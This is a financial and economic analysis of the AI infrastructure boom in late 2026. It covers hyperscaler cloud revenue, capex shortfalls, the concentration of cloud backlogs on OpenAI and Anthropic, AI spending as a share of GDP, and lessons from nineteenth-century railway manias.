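Three hyperscalers publish results for their cloud businesses, which rent out computing. The table combines Amazon's and Microsoft's own results with Azure's revenue from dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) and Google Cloud's revenue and margin from Gerut. The last column shows the backlog, the value of signed contracts for services a company has yet to deliver. Amazon's backlog figure comes from 鲍, who covered its earnings call, and Alphabet's from Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Microsoft's and Alphabet's backlogs include some contracts outside Azure and Google Cloud.

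| Business | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year | Operating margin | Backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | not published | $677 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 36% | $568 billion |

Together the three took in about $110 billion in the quarter, 56% more than a year earlier. On the June trend, the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow was growing by only 23% a year. Cloud growth is also speeding up. According to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google Cloud grew 82% in the second quarter. AWS grew 37%. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion.

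So far, demand has kept up with new computing capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it (D'Innocenzio). Microsoft's Amy Hood told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum).

Not all of this revenue comes from AI, and some of it won't recur. Google now sells complete TPU systems to customers who run them in their own buildings. It earns money only once from each system it sells, rather than for years as it would by renting the system out. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, quotes the head of Google Cloud calling these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. The same executive described growth without them as very strong.

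### Two forecasts from July

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. In an online discussion of it in July, a reader asked what would happen to its scenario if returns came late and investment shrank for several years. A co-author, probably Kokotajlo, replied that a funding winter was possible but that they didn't expect one, because the AI companies seemed close to automating AI research and large parts of white-collar work. To the extent that this was true, the co-author said, the companies' revenue and valuations would keep growing very fast.

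A commenter used Epoch AI's figures to argue that revenue could not keep pace. The hyperscalers had spent $148.4 billion on capex in the first quarter. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, from which the commenter estimated about $12.5 billion for the second quarter. The commenter suspected that the hyperscalers' spending on Anthropic's behalf exceeded the growth in its sales. If so, capex could grow no faster than operating cash flow, which was growing 23% a year. If efficiency improved by no more than 1.26 times a year, total progress would then be about 1.6 times a year instead of 2.

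Capex has not slowed, though the commenter expected it to. The five companies spent about $236 billion in the third quarter, 59% more than in the first, though part of the increase comes from counting Microsoft's finance leases. The companies used savings and outside money to spend more than their operating cash flow, which the commenter had treated as a limit. Looking only at Anthropic also leaves out most of the cloud providers' customers.

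Both forecasts could be right. The author ruled out a collapse in funding, while the commenter predicted a slower rise in spending. Revenue could grow fast enough to prevent a collapse but not a slowdown.

### How much revenue would close the gap?

A dollar of cloud revenue adds less than a dollar to operating cash flow, because the company has to pay for electricity, staff and tax. AWS and Google Cloud keep 36 to 39 cents as operating profit, after depreciation. Suppose that adding back depreciation and subtracting tax leaves 60 cents. Then

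extra yearly revenue needed = yearly cash shortfall / 0.6

The five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was negative $31.5 billion in the third quarter, or negative $126 billion at a yearly rate. If their capex stayed at that quarter's rate of about $944 billion a year, they would need $210 billion more revenue a year to bring free cash flow back to zero, assuming each extra dollar of revenue produced 60 cents of cash. They would need $252 billion if it produced 50 cents, and $180 billion if it produced 70 cents.

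Over the past year the three clouds added $157 billion to their yearly revenue. They would add $210 billion in about 16 months if they kept growing by the same dollar amount each year, or in less than a year if they kept the same percentage growth. Growth in advertising, software and retail would close the gap even sooner. So if capex stopped rising, AI revenue could plausibly lift the limit by the end of 2027.

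None of the companies has announced such a freeze. If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects in 2027, and Oracle spends $90 billion, their capex will be $146 billion above the third quarter's yearly rate. The extra revenue needed becomes

($126 billion + $146 billion) / 0.6 ≈ $453 billion

Another year of 56% growth would give the three clouds $246 billion, a little over half of that. The companies' other businesses or their investors would have to supply the remaining $124 billion of cash.

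The same is true of Amazon on a smaller scale. Growth of 40% would add about $74 billion to AWS's yearly revenue. If 60 cents of each added dollar became cash flow, Amazon would gain $44 billion, just enough to cover its $42.4 billion shortfall over the last twelve months. This would close the gap only if Amazon stopped raising its capex, and it plans to spend more in 2027.

### If chips last three years instead of six

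Even a company that stopped expanding would have to replace its chips as they failed or became too inefficient to run. So the revenue a given amount of capex has to bring in depends on how long the chips last.

Take $100 billion of capex. FactSet's estimate of the mix suggests that about $60 billion goes on processors and servers. Suppose these last six years, and that the other $40 billion goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20. The average yearly cost of replacing everything is

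$60 billion / 6 + $40 billion / 20 = $12 billion

At 60 cents of cash per dollar of revenue, the company needs $20 billion a year in revenue to pay for this and leave free cash flow at zero. If the chips last only three years, replacement costs $22 billion and the revenue needed rises to about $37 billion.

Zero free cash flow leaves nothing for investors, so the table also shows the revenue needed to recover the cost and earn 10% a year on it. The last row applies this calculation to the roughly $490 billion that the five hyperscalers spent on capex in the year to May 2026, according to FactSet.

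| Yearly revenue needed | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per $100 billion of capex, for zero free cash flow | $20 billion | $37 billion |
| Per $100 billion of capex, for a 10% return | $31 billion | $48 billion |
| On $490 billion of capex, for a 10% return | $151 billion | $235 billion |

The three clouds' actual increase of $157 billion falls just inside the six-year column. If the $490 billion of spending produced that increase, it is returning about 11% a year. If the chips last only three years, the spending would not recover its cost, because breaking even would take about $180 billion of revenue a year.

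This is a rough test. It leaves out Oracle's cloud revenue and what Meta and Google earn by using AI in their own advertising, so it probably understates the return. But it also counts one-time sales of TPU systems as if they recurred, and it assumes that rents hold up for a chip's whole life, although today's rents reflect a shortage. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, which makes replacement cheaper but also lowers what customers will pay for the old ones.

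The companies generally assume that their chips will have useful lives of five or six years. FactSet reports that investors such as Michael Burry have argued for three or four. The strong resale market for older Nvidia chips supports the companies' assumption for now, but a lender or shareholder who believes Burry should regard most of the current spending as loss-making.

### Why profitable projects still drain cash

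A company pays for a data centre before earning anything from it, starting with the land, buildings and power connections. Meta's Hyperion campus was under construction in 2025, but Meta doesn't start renting it until 2029. Servers go in last and can bring in revenue within months if customers are waiting. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that about 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 capex was for servers, so as much as 40% could bring in no revenue for a year or more.

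If spending were steady, the delay would hardly matter, because last year's data centres would be earning while the company built this year's. When spending grows quickly, the earlier data centres are too few to pay for the new ones. Suppose every $100 of capex brings in nothing in the year the company spends it, then $25 of cash in each of the next six years. That is $150 in all, a return of about 13% a year. If capex grows at a rate *g*, the share of this year's capex that earlier projects can pay for is

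0.25 × (1 − (1 + *g*)^−6) / *g*

| Growth in capex | Share covered by earlier projects |
| --- | --- |
| None | 150% |
| 13% a year | 100% |
| 37% a year | 57% |
| 70% a year | 34% |

Each project is equally profitable in every row. The cash runs out only because capex grows faster than the projects' rate of return, and earnings exactly cover capex when the two rates are equal. Another year of delay would reduce the bottom figure from 34% to 20%. Projects would have to return about $73 a year on every $100 invested to pay for growth of 70% a year out of their own earnings.

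By this reasoning, if last year's capex returns about 11%, cloud companies could grow by only about 11% a year using what their new data centres earn. They have grown much faster because Google had search advertising, Microsoft had Office and Amazon had its older cloud business. Cash from those businesses easily covered AI spending while it was small, but no longer does at four of the five hyperscalers.

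The cash-flow limit restrains the growth of spending much more than its level. A company that stops increasing its spending can go from a large shortfall to a surplus within a few years without closing any data centres. This supports the view in *Plan A* that funding need not collapse, but it also means that revenue alone is unlikely to sustain the 70% spending growth of recent years.

Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research in London, expects the gap to persist. In September he projected that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend $1.8 trillion on capital investment through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash their underlying businesses would generate (Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). That shortfall is a third of the spending and nearly as large as the five hyperscalers' total debt in mid-2026.

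The $1.8 trillion spending estimate looks low. If the period begins with 2026, the four companies' current plans and Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027 would bring spending to $1.73 trillion with a year still to go. Fontanelli's estimate of their cash may also be low, since it implies only $1.2 trillion over the period. The $600 billion is therefore better taken as a rough guide to the size of the gap than as a forecast of what the companies will have to raise.

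### Customers who pay with investors' money

Cloud revenue is most reassuring when it comes from businesses that pay for computing out of their own sales. But a growing share comes from frontier developers, which cover some of their costs with investors' money.

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is unusually visible. dasTECHNO reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that dealings with OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole fiscal year to June. The $10 billion equals 30% of Azure's revenue, although some of it is a share of OpenAI's sales and not payment for computing. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged $6 billion a quarter last fiscal year. If it was no higher than that in the same quarter a year ago, it has since grown by at least $4 billion, equal to more than a third of Azure's growth of about $10.8 billion.

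Microsoft collected about $8.8 billion of that $10 billion in cash, because the amount OpenAI owed it rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion over the quarter.

In July, Murugaboopathy and Dogra cited Microsoft's statement that its whole AI business had passed $37 billion a year in revenue. If that figure includes the money from OpenAI, OpenAI probably accounts for most of it.

How much this matters depends on what the developers earn. At its May rate, Anthropic took in nearly $12 billion a quarter, more than the nearly $10 billion that Josh You estimated it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That revenue could have covered its computing, but not all its salaries and other costs as well. OpenAI's position looks weaker, though its revenue figure is older. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, but OpenAI's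 dealings with Microsoft alone are now worth $40 billion a year. OpenAI's sales have presumably grown since then, but it also has to pay Oracle and other suppliers.

Some of the investors' money comes from the hyperscalers themselves. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Suppose the hypothetical company Alder buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends the whole amount on Alder's computing. Alder pays $4 billion in running costs, so its operating cash flow rises by $6 billion. Buying shares isn't capex, so its free cash flow also rises by $6 billion. But after paying for the shares, Alder has $4 billion less cash. It owns a stake that may prove valuable, but free cash flow, the measure investors watch, rose because Alder gave its customer the money to buy its computing.

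Hyperscalers also buy from one another. Meta and Oracle, for example, signed new agreements with AWS in the third quarter. Their payments will raise Amazon's operating cash flow and lower their own, leaving the five companies' combined operating cash flow unchanged. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

### How firm is the backlog?

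The backlogs of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet total about $1.82 trillion, more than four years of their cloud revenue at the current rate. These signed contracts will bring in cash only if customers can pay when payment is due, though a lender might reasonably treat them as safer than a forecast.

The companies don't give a full breakdown by customer, but public commitments allow a minimum estimate:

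- Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $278.5 billion, according to its prospectus.
- OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Even if everything Microsoft has earned from OpenAI since July 2025 counted towards that, about $216 billion would remain.

These total $495 billion to $529 billion, or 27% to 29% of the three backlogs. The true share is higher because OpenAI also has contracts with AWS. OpenAI's commitment makes up about a third of Microsoft's backlog. Oracle, which is not included in this total, depends on OpenAI even more.

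A quarter or more of the future revenue therefore depends on two companies whose spending commitments far exceed their current revenue. Anthropic's commitments equal about six years of revenue at its May rate. If investors lost confidence in AI, the developers would find it harder to pay the hyperscalers just as the hyperscalers found it harder to borrow. A backlog spread across thousands of banks, retailers and manufacturers would not fail all at once.

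The hyperscalers could absorb the loss of OpenAI and Anthropic as customers much more easily now than in 2028. If both had stopped paying in the third quarter, the five companies would have lost roughly $20 billion of revenue and, at 60 cents of cash flow per dollar of revenue, $12 billion of cash flow. Their shortfall would have grown from $31.5 billion to about $44 billion. Microsoft would still have had a surplus, and because demand exceeded supply, it could probably have rented much of the freed capacity to other customers. By 2028, the hyperscalers will have built the extra data centres that these contracts call for, and other customers may no longer be waiting.

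## What would a limit set by the whole economy be, and how near is it?

Even if customers and investors keep supplying the money, AI companies have to compete with everyone else for savings, chips, electricity and workers. The GDP cap is a rough attempt to quantify that competition. If the economy holds AI spending down, it will do so through prices that companies have to pay or permissions that they can't get. Passing 1% or 5% of GDP has no particular effect by itself, and Amazon doesn't compare its capex with national output before it orders servers.

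### What the percentage could stand for

A limit set by the whole economy could mean a shortage of savings. Households, companies and foreign lenders supply only so much savings each year, and governments borrow a large part of it. When AI companies want to borrow more, lenders can charge everyone higher interest rates, and some other borrowers drop their plans. This is called crowding out, which happens when one use of savings and resources pushes up interest rates and prices and so reduces other investment or consumption. The signs would be rising interest rates and weak investment outside AI.

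Real resources can also run short. A company with unlimited credit still can't install memory chips that nobody has made, or hire electricians who already have work. Rising prices, late deliveries and orders placed years ahead would signal such shortages.

Political resistance is harder to tie to a percentage of national output, because a town may block a data centre for reasons unrelated to the size of the economy. It would show up as refused building permits, special electricity charges or new taxes.

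These pressures would stop spending at different levels. Savings and memory chips cross borders easily, so their limits depend on the world economy, but a single county can run out of electricians. A forecaster who picks 1% or 5% of GDP is guessing where the first of these shortages becomes severe. That point is higher if other users readily cut back or producers expand quickly.

### How large the share is now

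Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put investment in AI data centres and their equipment at about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022.

To separate AI from other computing, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributed everything above it to AI. It then added data centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. This method is inaccurate if non-AI purchases have departed from the earlier trend. For example, it understates AI spending if companies have bought fewer office computers to pay for AI. But *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), also gives a figure of 0.8% for American data centres and computer-equipment factories.

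Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives a much larger figure. It projects that total AI capex will approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, about 3% of US GDP or almost 1% of world output. The figures differ mainly because the 0.8% counts only above-trend spending inside the United States, while the 3% is AI spending in all countries divided by US GDP.

Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026) gives a figure in between. The five hyperscalers' capex in the first quarter was about $150 billion, or 2% of that quarter's US GDP, including data centres abroad and non-AI purchases. Counting software gives larger shares. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* gets 3.5% by adding all American software investment to computers and data centres, and AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) gets about 8% from a broader category of equipment and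 software. But that broader category was already about 4% of GDP in 2016, so much of it has little to do with the present boom.

Companies draw on savings and buy chips in world markets, so the most consistent way to judge a shortage of either is to compare worldwide AI spending with world output, which gives about 1%. The 0.8% figure is more useful for judging the strain on American builders and power companies.

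### When the share would reach 5% or 10%

If capex grows 70% a year and GDP grows 5% in current dollars, the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.70/1.05, or 1.62, each year. The time until the share reaches some target is

years = ln(target share / present share) / ln(1.70 / 1.05)

The 5% combines real growth of 2.3%, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, with inflation of a little under 3%. The table starts from the 3% figure. It also shows two slower paths: the 37% growth implied by Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027, and the roughly 20% a year implied by AllianceBernstein's forecast that the five hyperscalers' capex will rise from $768 billion in 2026 to nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030.

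| Growth in capex | From 3% to 5% of US GDP | From 3% to 10% of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% a year | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 37% a year | 1.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 20% a year | 3.8 years | 9.0 years |

If the share starts at 0.8% instead, growth of 70% a year would take it to 5% in 3.8 years and to 10% in 5.2 years. The choice of measure therefore moves the date by almost three years, about as much as raising the cap from 5% to 20%.

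The slowest path deserves some suspicion. AllianceBernstein itself notes that the companies' capex plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

Ordinary improvements in economic growth would barely delay the point at which AI capex reaches a given share of GDP. The IMF modelled a scenario in which AI investment earns high returns and raises productivity sooner than expected. World GDP in 2029 would be 0.6% higher than in its main forecast, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an account of the October outlook in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报. Even if US GDP were 1% higher, capex growing at 70% a year would reach any given share of it only about a week later.

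At 10% of US GDP, AI capex would be about $3.8 trillion a year. If the whole industry's finances followed the June trend for the hyperscalers, companies would have to cover more than half of that with outside money or savings.

### The developers' share of the world's computing

Frontier developers can keep increasing their compute quickly for a while, even if the industry as a whole can't, by taking a larger share of the world's total. In May Epoch AI estimated that the five best-supplied developers, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20%. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's total about threefold.

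A developer growing faster than the industry takes a larger share of it each year. In Epoch's illustration, two developers start with a combined 20% of the total and grow at those rates, so their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The limit arrives sooner if several other developers are also expanding.

After that, the developers can grow only as fast as the industry installs new machines. Newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 while hyperscaler capex grew about 70%, so each dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much as the year before. Fourfold growth would then need

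4 / 1.6 = 2.5 times as much capex each year

If computing per dollar improved by only 1.3 times a year, the longer-run rate, capex would have to triple each year. Epoch supposes that AI capex might be $1 trillion in 2027. If it then grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach about $6.3 trillion in 2029, a sixth of US GDP. Epoch concluded that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. The IMF's optimistic scenario has far slower economic growth than that.

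The argument depends on uncertain estimates of who uses which chips, and Epoch called its figures tentative. But halving the developers' initial share would delay the limit by only about two and a half years. The argument also doesn't imply a sudden stop, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add machines to their stock, each generation of chips is better, and researchers can keep training new models on the machines they already have.

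A limit on the industry's capex might therefore take several years to affect the largest training runs. The slowdown could then be sharp, because developers would no longer get extra growth from taking a larger share of the industry's spending.

### Are savings already scarce?

In September the US Federal Reserve raised its main rate to 3.75–4%, and the yield on ten-year US government debt reached 5%. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, attributed the higher yield to stronger economic growth, the war with Iran and the hyperscalers' borrowing. "The competition for capital is real," he said (Roytburg, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, 2026). The yield was 5.06% in early December (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs*, 2026).

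The reasoning behind Warsh's third point is that an insurer that buys Amazon's bonds has less money left for government debt, so the government must offer a higher yield to attract another buyer. In *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, Ma (2026) called this crowding out in reverse, because economists used to worry that government borrowing would displace companies.

Brooks (2026) argues in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* that the government's budget deficit, rather than AI spending, is pushing up yields. American companies outside finance, as a group, still saved more than they invested in the first quarter of 2026. During the technology boom around 2000, they became net borrowers, and for a few years their borrowing matched the country's total borrowing from abroad. Brooks also points out that long-term yields have been rising for several years across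 much of the rich world, which would be odd if American data centres were the main cause.

But a group of companies can push interest rates up by saving less, even if it doesn't become a net borrower. Over the year to September, the twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by about $147 billion, nearly half a per cent of US GDP. That reduces the supply of savings about as much as an equal rise in the government's deficit would. Brooks's data also end before most of the hyperscalers' cash shortfall appeared. The deficit may well explain most of the level of yields, while AI borrowing explains some of the recent rise.

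PIMCO, one of the lenders to Meta's Hyperion project, thinks people overstate the AI effect. Roytburg reports that it attributes most of the rise to the Iran conflict and to investors' expectation that Warsh would raise rates. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* also examined market interest rates for future years around major model releases since 2023. It found that investors had, if anything, lowered their expectations of the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. This is better evidence of how investors think AI will affect the economy than of the effect of borrowing, because a model release gives investors little information about next month's bond sales. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that experts were still arguing over the effect in mid-November.

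Another test is whether investment outside AI has fallen. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018 (Horwich 2026, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*). AI investment has surged while the shares going to housing and other construction have fallen. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga 2026) found the same pattern in 2025. Spending on information technology added 7.6 percentage points to investment growth in the first quarter, but total investment grew by 7.1%. All other investment combined therefore shrank slightly, and it shrank again in each of the next two quarters.

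Crowding out could explain this, but so could the Fed's earlier interest rate rises, which were meant to fight inflation and would have discouraged house building even without data centres. However, Aldasoro and colleagues compared 32 economies and found that total investment tended to be higher in those best prepared for AI, which suggests that business investment had not displaced housing or public projects. Their comparison ends in 2025, though, and well-prepared countries differ from the others in many ways.

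The boom also reduces savings indirectly. Alisdair McKay, one of the Minneapolis economists, estimated that Americans spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of stock market wealth. At that rate, the gains since late 2022 add consumption worth half to one per cent of GDP a year, about as much as AI investment on Epoch's narrower measure.

If AI spending pushed up interest rates, housing investment would fall long before AI investment did. Raising a 30-year mortgage rate from 6% to 7% increases the monthly payment by 11%. For a data centre with six-year chips, as in the earlier example, raising the required return from 10% to 11% increases the revenue it needs by only about 4%, because most of the yearly cost is replacing equipment that wears out quickly. Scarce savings would therefore hold down other investment first, leaving AI with a larger share of the total. They would restrain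 AI spending only after interest rates had risen much further, or once lenders had singled out AI companies for worse terms.

### Memory, workers and late deliveries

Shortages of real resources are easier to find. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is "becoming a binding constraint as models scale", according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's ordinary computer memory and most of its high-bandwidth memory. Buyers outside AI are paying more too. Horwich reports that Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25% in June and that Nintendo is raising the price of its Switch 2 console, both citing memory and storage costs.

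Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% so far that year. These prices normally fall as newer chips arrive.

Skilled workers are scarce in some places. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, told reporters in February that employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, couldn't hire heating and cooling technicians because data centres had taken them all (Axios, *How AI complicates things for the Fed*, 2026). That is only one city, but the IMF warned in October that, across the whole economy, AI spending had increased demand for construction services, land, energy and skilled labour before AI had raised productivity widely enough to offset the pressure on prices (中国证券报).

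The best example of late deliveries holding down spending is Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its 2026 plan, which Fitzgerald attributes to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Microsoft had cash left over and a top credit rating, so a lack of money probably wasn't the cause. But the cut was less than 3% of the plan, and a late delivery usually postpones spending instead of cancelling it.

Buyers have responded to scarcity by reserving supply years ahead. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments includes multiyear agreements for computing equipment, inventory and energy. These agreements give Alphabet priority but leave less for buyers who order later.

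Higher prices for tablets, electricity and mortgages could also turn voters against data centres. Brooks thinks the view that AI drives up interest rates is popular in Washington because it distracts from the deficit. If so, AI companies could take the blame for borrowing costs they only partly cause. Central banks may restrain the boom too. The IMF advised that they would need to tighten monetary policy further if technology investment and commodity prices kept adding to inflation. But a central bank can't raise interest rates for data centres alone, and higher rates would hurt house builders first.

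### How imports spread the burden

Suppose a company called Alder buys $10 billion of servers, $8 billion of them imported. Investment in Alder's country rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $8 billion. GDP counts only what the country produces, so it rises by $2 billion. Most of the engineers, factories and electricity used to make the servers are abroad.

American AI spending works in much the same way. US companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and Korea make most of them, and assemblers in Asia and Mexico put together many of the servers, as Carpinelli and colleagues describe. Soto and colleagues found that when imports rose sharply in a quarter, they cancelled much of what AI investment added to US growth. The 0.8% share includes spending on imported equipment, so it overstates how much American labour and machinery the boom is using.

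Imports also ease the demand for American savings. When Taiwanese and Korean companies earn dollars from chips, they or their banks can invest those dollars in American bonds and shares. Foreign savings then pay for part of the data centres, and US interest rates rise less than they would in a closed economy.

Other countries share the cost through prices. Aldasoro and colleagues found that export prices had risen faster than import prices in Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, making those economies richer than their output alone would suggest. Five companies brought in 43% of Korea's export earnings in early 2026, up from 27% two years before. Countries that import AI equipment have tended to lose because they pay more for the same goods. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the US and China accounted for over three quarters of net imports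 of this equipment. Smaller countries are therefore bidding against two very large buyers.

US GDP is a poor basis for a cap on chip spending because American companies can draw on factories worldwide, though they share those factories with every other buyer. Power and buildings have to be where the data centre is, but companies can build in another country when one runs short. By most estimates, about half of the world's data centre capacity is already outside the United States.

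### If physical supply is the binding limit

Physical supply could hold back AI before either company finances or the wider economy does. Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that this has already happened there. But the four largest spenders increased their capex by 22% in a single quarter despite the shortages, so it doesn't seem to have happened across the industry.

But spending can keep rising when supply is short, because buyers bid up the price of the available supply. With chips improving at their usual pace, 70% more capex buys about 2.2 times as much compute. If scarcity makes the same computing 30% more expensive, 70% more capex buys only about 1.31 times as much (1.7/1.3). Capex as a share of GDP rises equally fast in both cases. A model that caps spending relative to GDP and assumes steadily cheaper computing would leave out most of the slowdown in compute growth in the second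 case.

Prices for new machines have probably risen less than 30%, since the 30% increase was in rents. But scarcity could last. Aldasoro and colleagues found that investment by AI companies has far exceeded investment by chipmakers, which puts upward pressure on prices. New chip factories take years to build, and a manufacturer that doubts the boom will continue has good reason to build cautiously.

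Physical limits also affect the companies' finances, for better and for worse. A hyperscaler that can't get its servers on time keeps its cash for longer, as Microsoft did. Scarcity lets cloud companies charge more for the machines they already own, which raises their operating cash flow. But it also makes new machines cost more, and if a company buys at the peak, rents may have fallen by the time its data centre opens.

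AllianceBernstein expects shortages of land, power, labour and water to slow and prolong the boom, not stop it. If so, AI spending would reach any given share of GDP later than the 70% trend implies, and companies would have more time for revenue to catch up with their capex.

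## What ended earlier investment booms?

If companies usually run out of money before an economy runs out of savings, workers or materials, earlier booms should have ended when funding dried up, and at very different shares of GDP. If there is a real GDP cap, they should have ended at roughly the same share. In June the BIS compared the AI boom with those in canals, railways and the internet. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the earlier booms ended in "an eventual reversal in investment" and brought on recessions. The quoted conclusion doesn't explain why investment reversed.

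### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's Railway Mania was much larger relative to the economy than the AI boom is now. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts railway investment in 1847 at £43.9 million, which was 7.3% of GDP and half of all investment in the country. For the US in 2025, 7.3% of GDP would be about $2.2 trillion.

Nearly all the money came from individuals, who bought part-paid shares. A buyer might pay a £5 deposit on a £50 railway share and owe the other £45, which the directors could demand in instalments, known as calls, as building went on. Someone with £50 of savings could put down deposits on ten such shares and owe another £450. Investors could therefore promise far more in 1845 than they would be able to pay in 1847.

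Share prices peaked in July 1845, before the companies had spent most of the money, and fell 64% over the next four years. The table uses Odlyzko's yearly figures.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | All other investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £33 million |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £39 million |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £44 million |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £38 million |
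| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | £35 million |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £34 million |

In the autumn of 1847 Britain had a banking panic. Food was scarce, consumer prices had risen 17% in a year, and many people blamed rising interest rates on railway calls, which required shareholders to pay further instalments on their shares. The Times described a battle of "life or death between railways and trade". The panic ended after the government told the Bank of England to lend more than the law allowed.

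The yearly figures only partly support the impression that the economy was reaching its limit. Other investment rose alongside railway investment until 1847. Total investment rose from 8.6% of GDP to 14.6% in two years, so the economy supplied far more savings than a forecaster in 1845 would probably have thought possible. The strain may have fallen mostly on merchants' short-term credit, which these figures don't include.

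The panic did not end the boom by itself either. Odlyzko thinks it had little effect on railway investment. That understates the 25% fall in 1848, but the companies still spent more that year than in 1846. Investment fell most steeply in 1850, by 47%, after railways had slashed their dividends and the public had learned of false accounting by George Hudson, the best-known promoter.

New railway projects had become scarcer well before the panic of 1847. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 4,538 miles in 1846 but only 1,354 in 1847, and promoters had submitted most of the 1847 plans in November 1846. In 1850 it authorised eight miles. Spending fell later than approvals because lines took years to build, shareholders still owed instalments on their shares, and a half-built line earned nothing.

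The lines that did open earned too little. Official forecasts had implied a return of about 7% on the capital. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40% lower, and running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%. With revenue 35% below forecast, the return works out at

7% × 0.65 × (0.5 / 0.6) / 1.5 ≈ 2.5%

Government bonds paid about 3%.

The railways themselves stayed in use. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 7,300 in 1852, and its revenue more than doubled between 1849 and 1860. But ordinary shareholders never earned the returns they had hoped for, and in 1855 The Economist called the railways "great failures" commercially.

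An investment boom can continue through a financial panic and still make money for its investors. During an earlier British railway mania, spending nearly doubled in 1837, a year of panic and depression, and kept growing until it reached 2% of GDP in 1839. Odlyzko found in *This time is different* (2010) that this mania was profitable for investors.

### American railways before 1873

American railways relied more on debt. In 1871 they had $1.5 billion of bonds outstanding and $1.2 billion of shares, according to Global Financial Data's *The Growth of Railroads in the United States*. Governments also helped pay for them, so this boom was only partly privately funded.

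Estimates of the size of the American railway boom vary widely. The World Bank (2026) reports that companies built 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871, often in remote areas, and puts railway spending in the 1860s at about 2% of GDP. Roberts, in *AI and the railway mania*, says American railway investment eventually reached 6% of GDP.

A railway across thinly settled country earned little until it was finished, so its builders had to keep selling bonds. Jay Cooke and Company, the largest investment bank in the United States, was the main backer of one such railway, the Northern Pacific. Then a financial crisis in Europe led investors to sell American railway bonds, leaving more on the market than buyers would take. Cooke's bank collapsed on 18 September 1873 (The Spectator's *The Panic of 1873 seems eerily familiar*).

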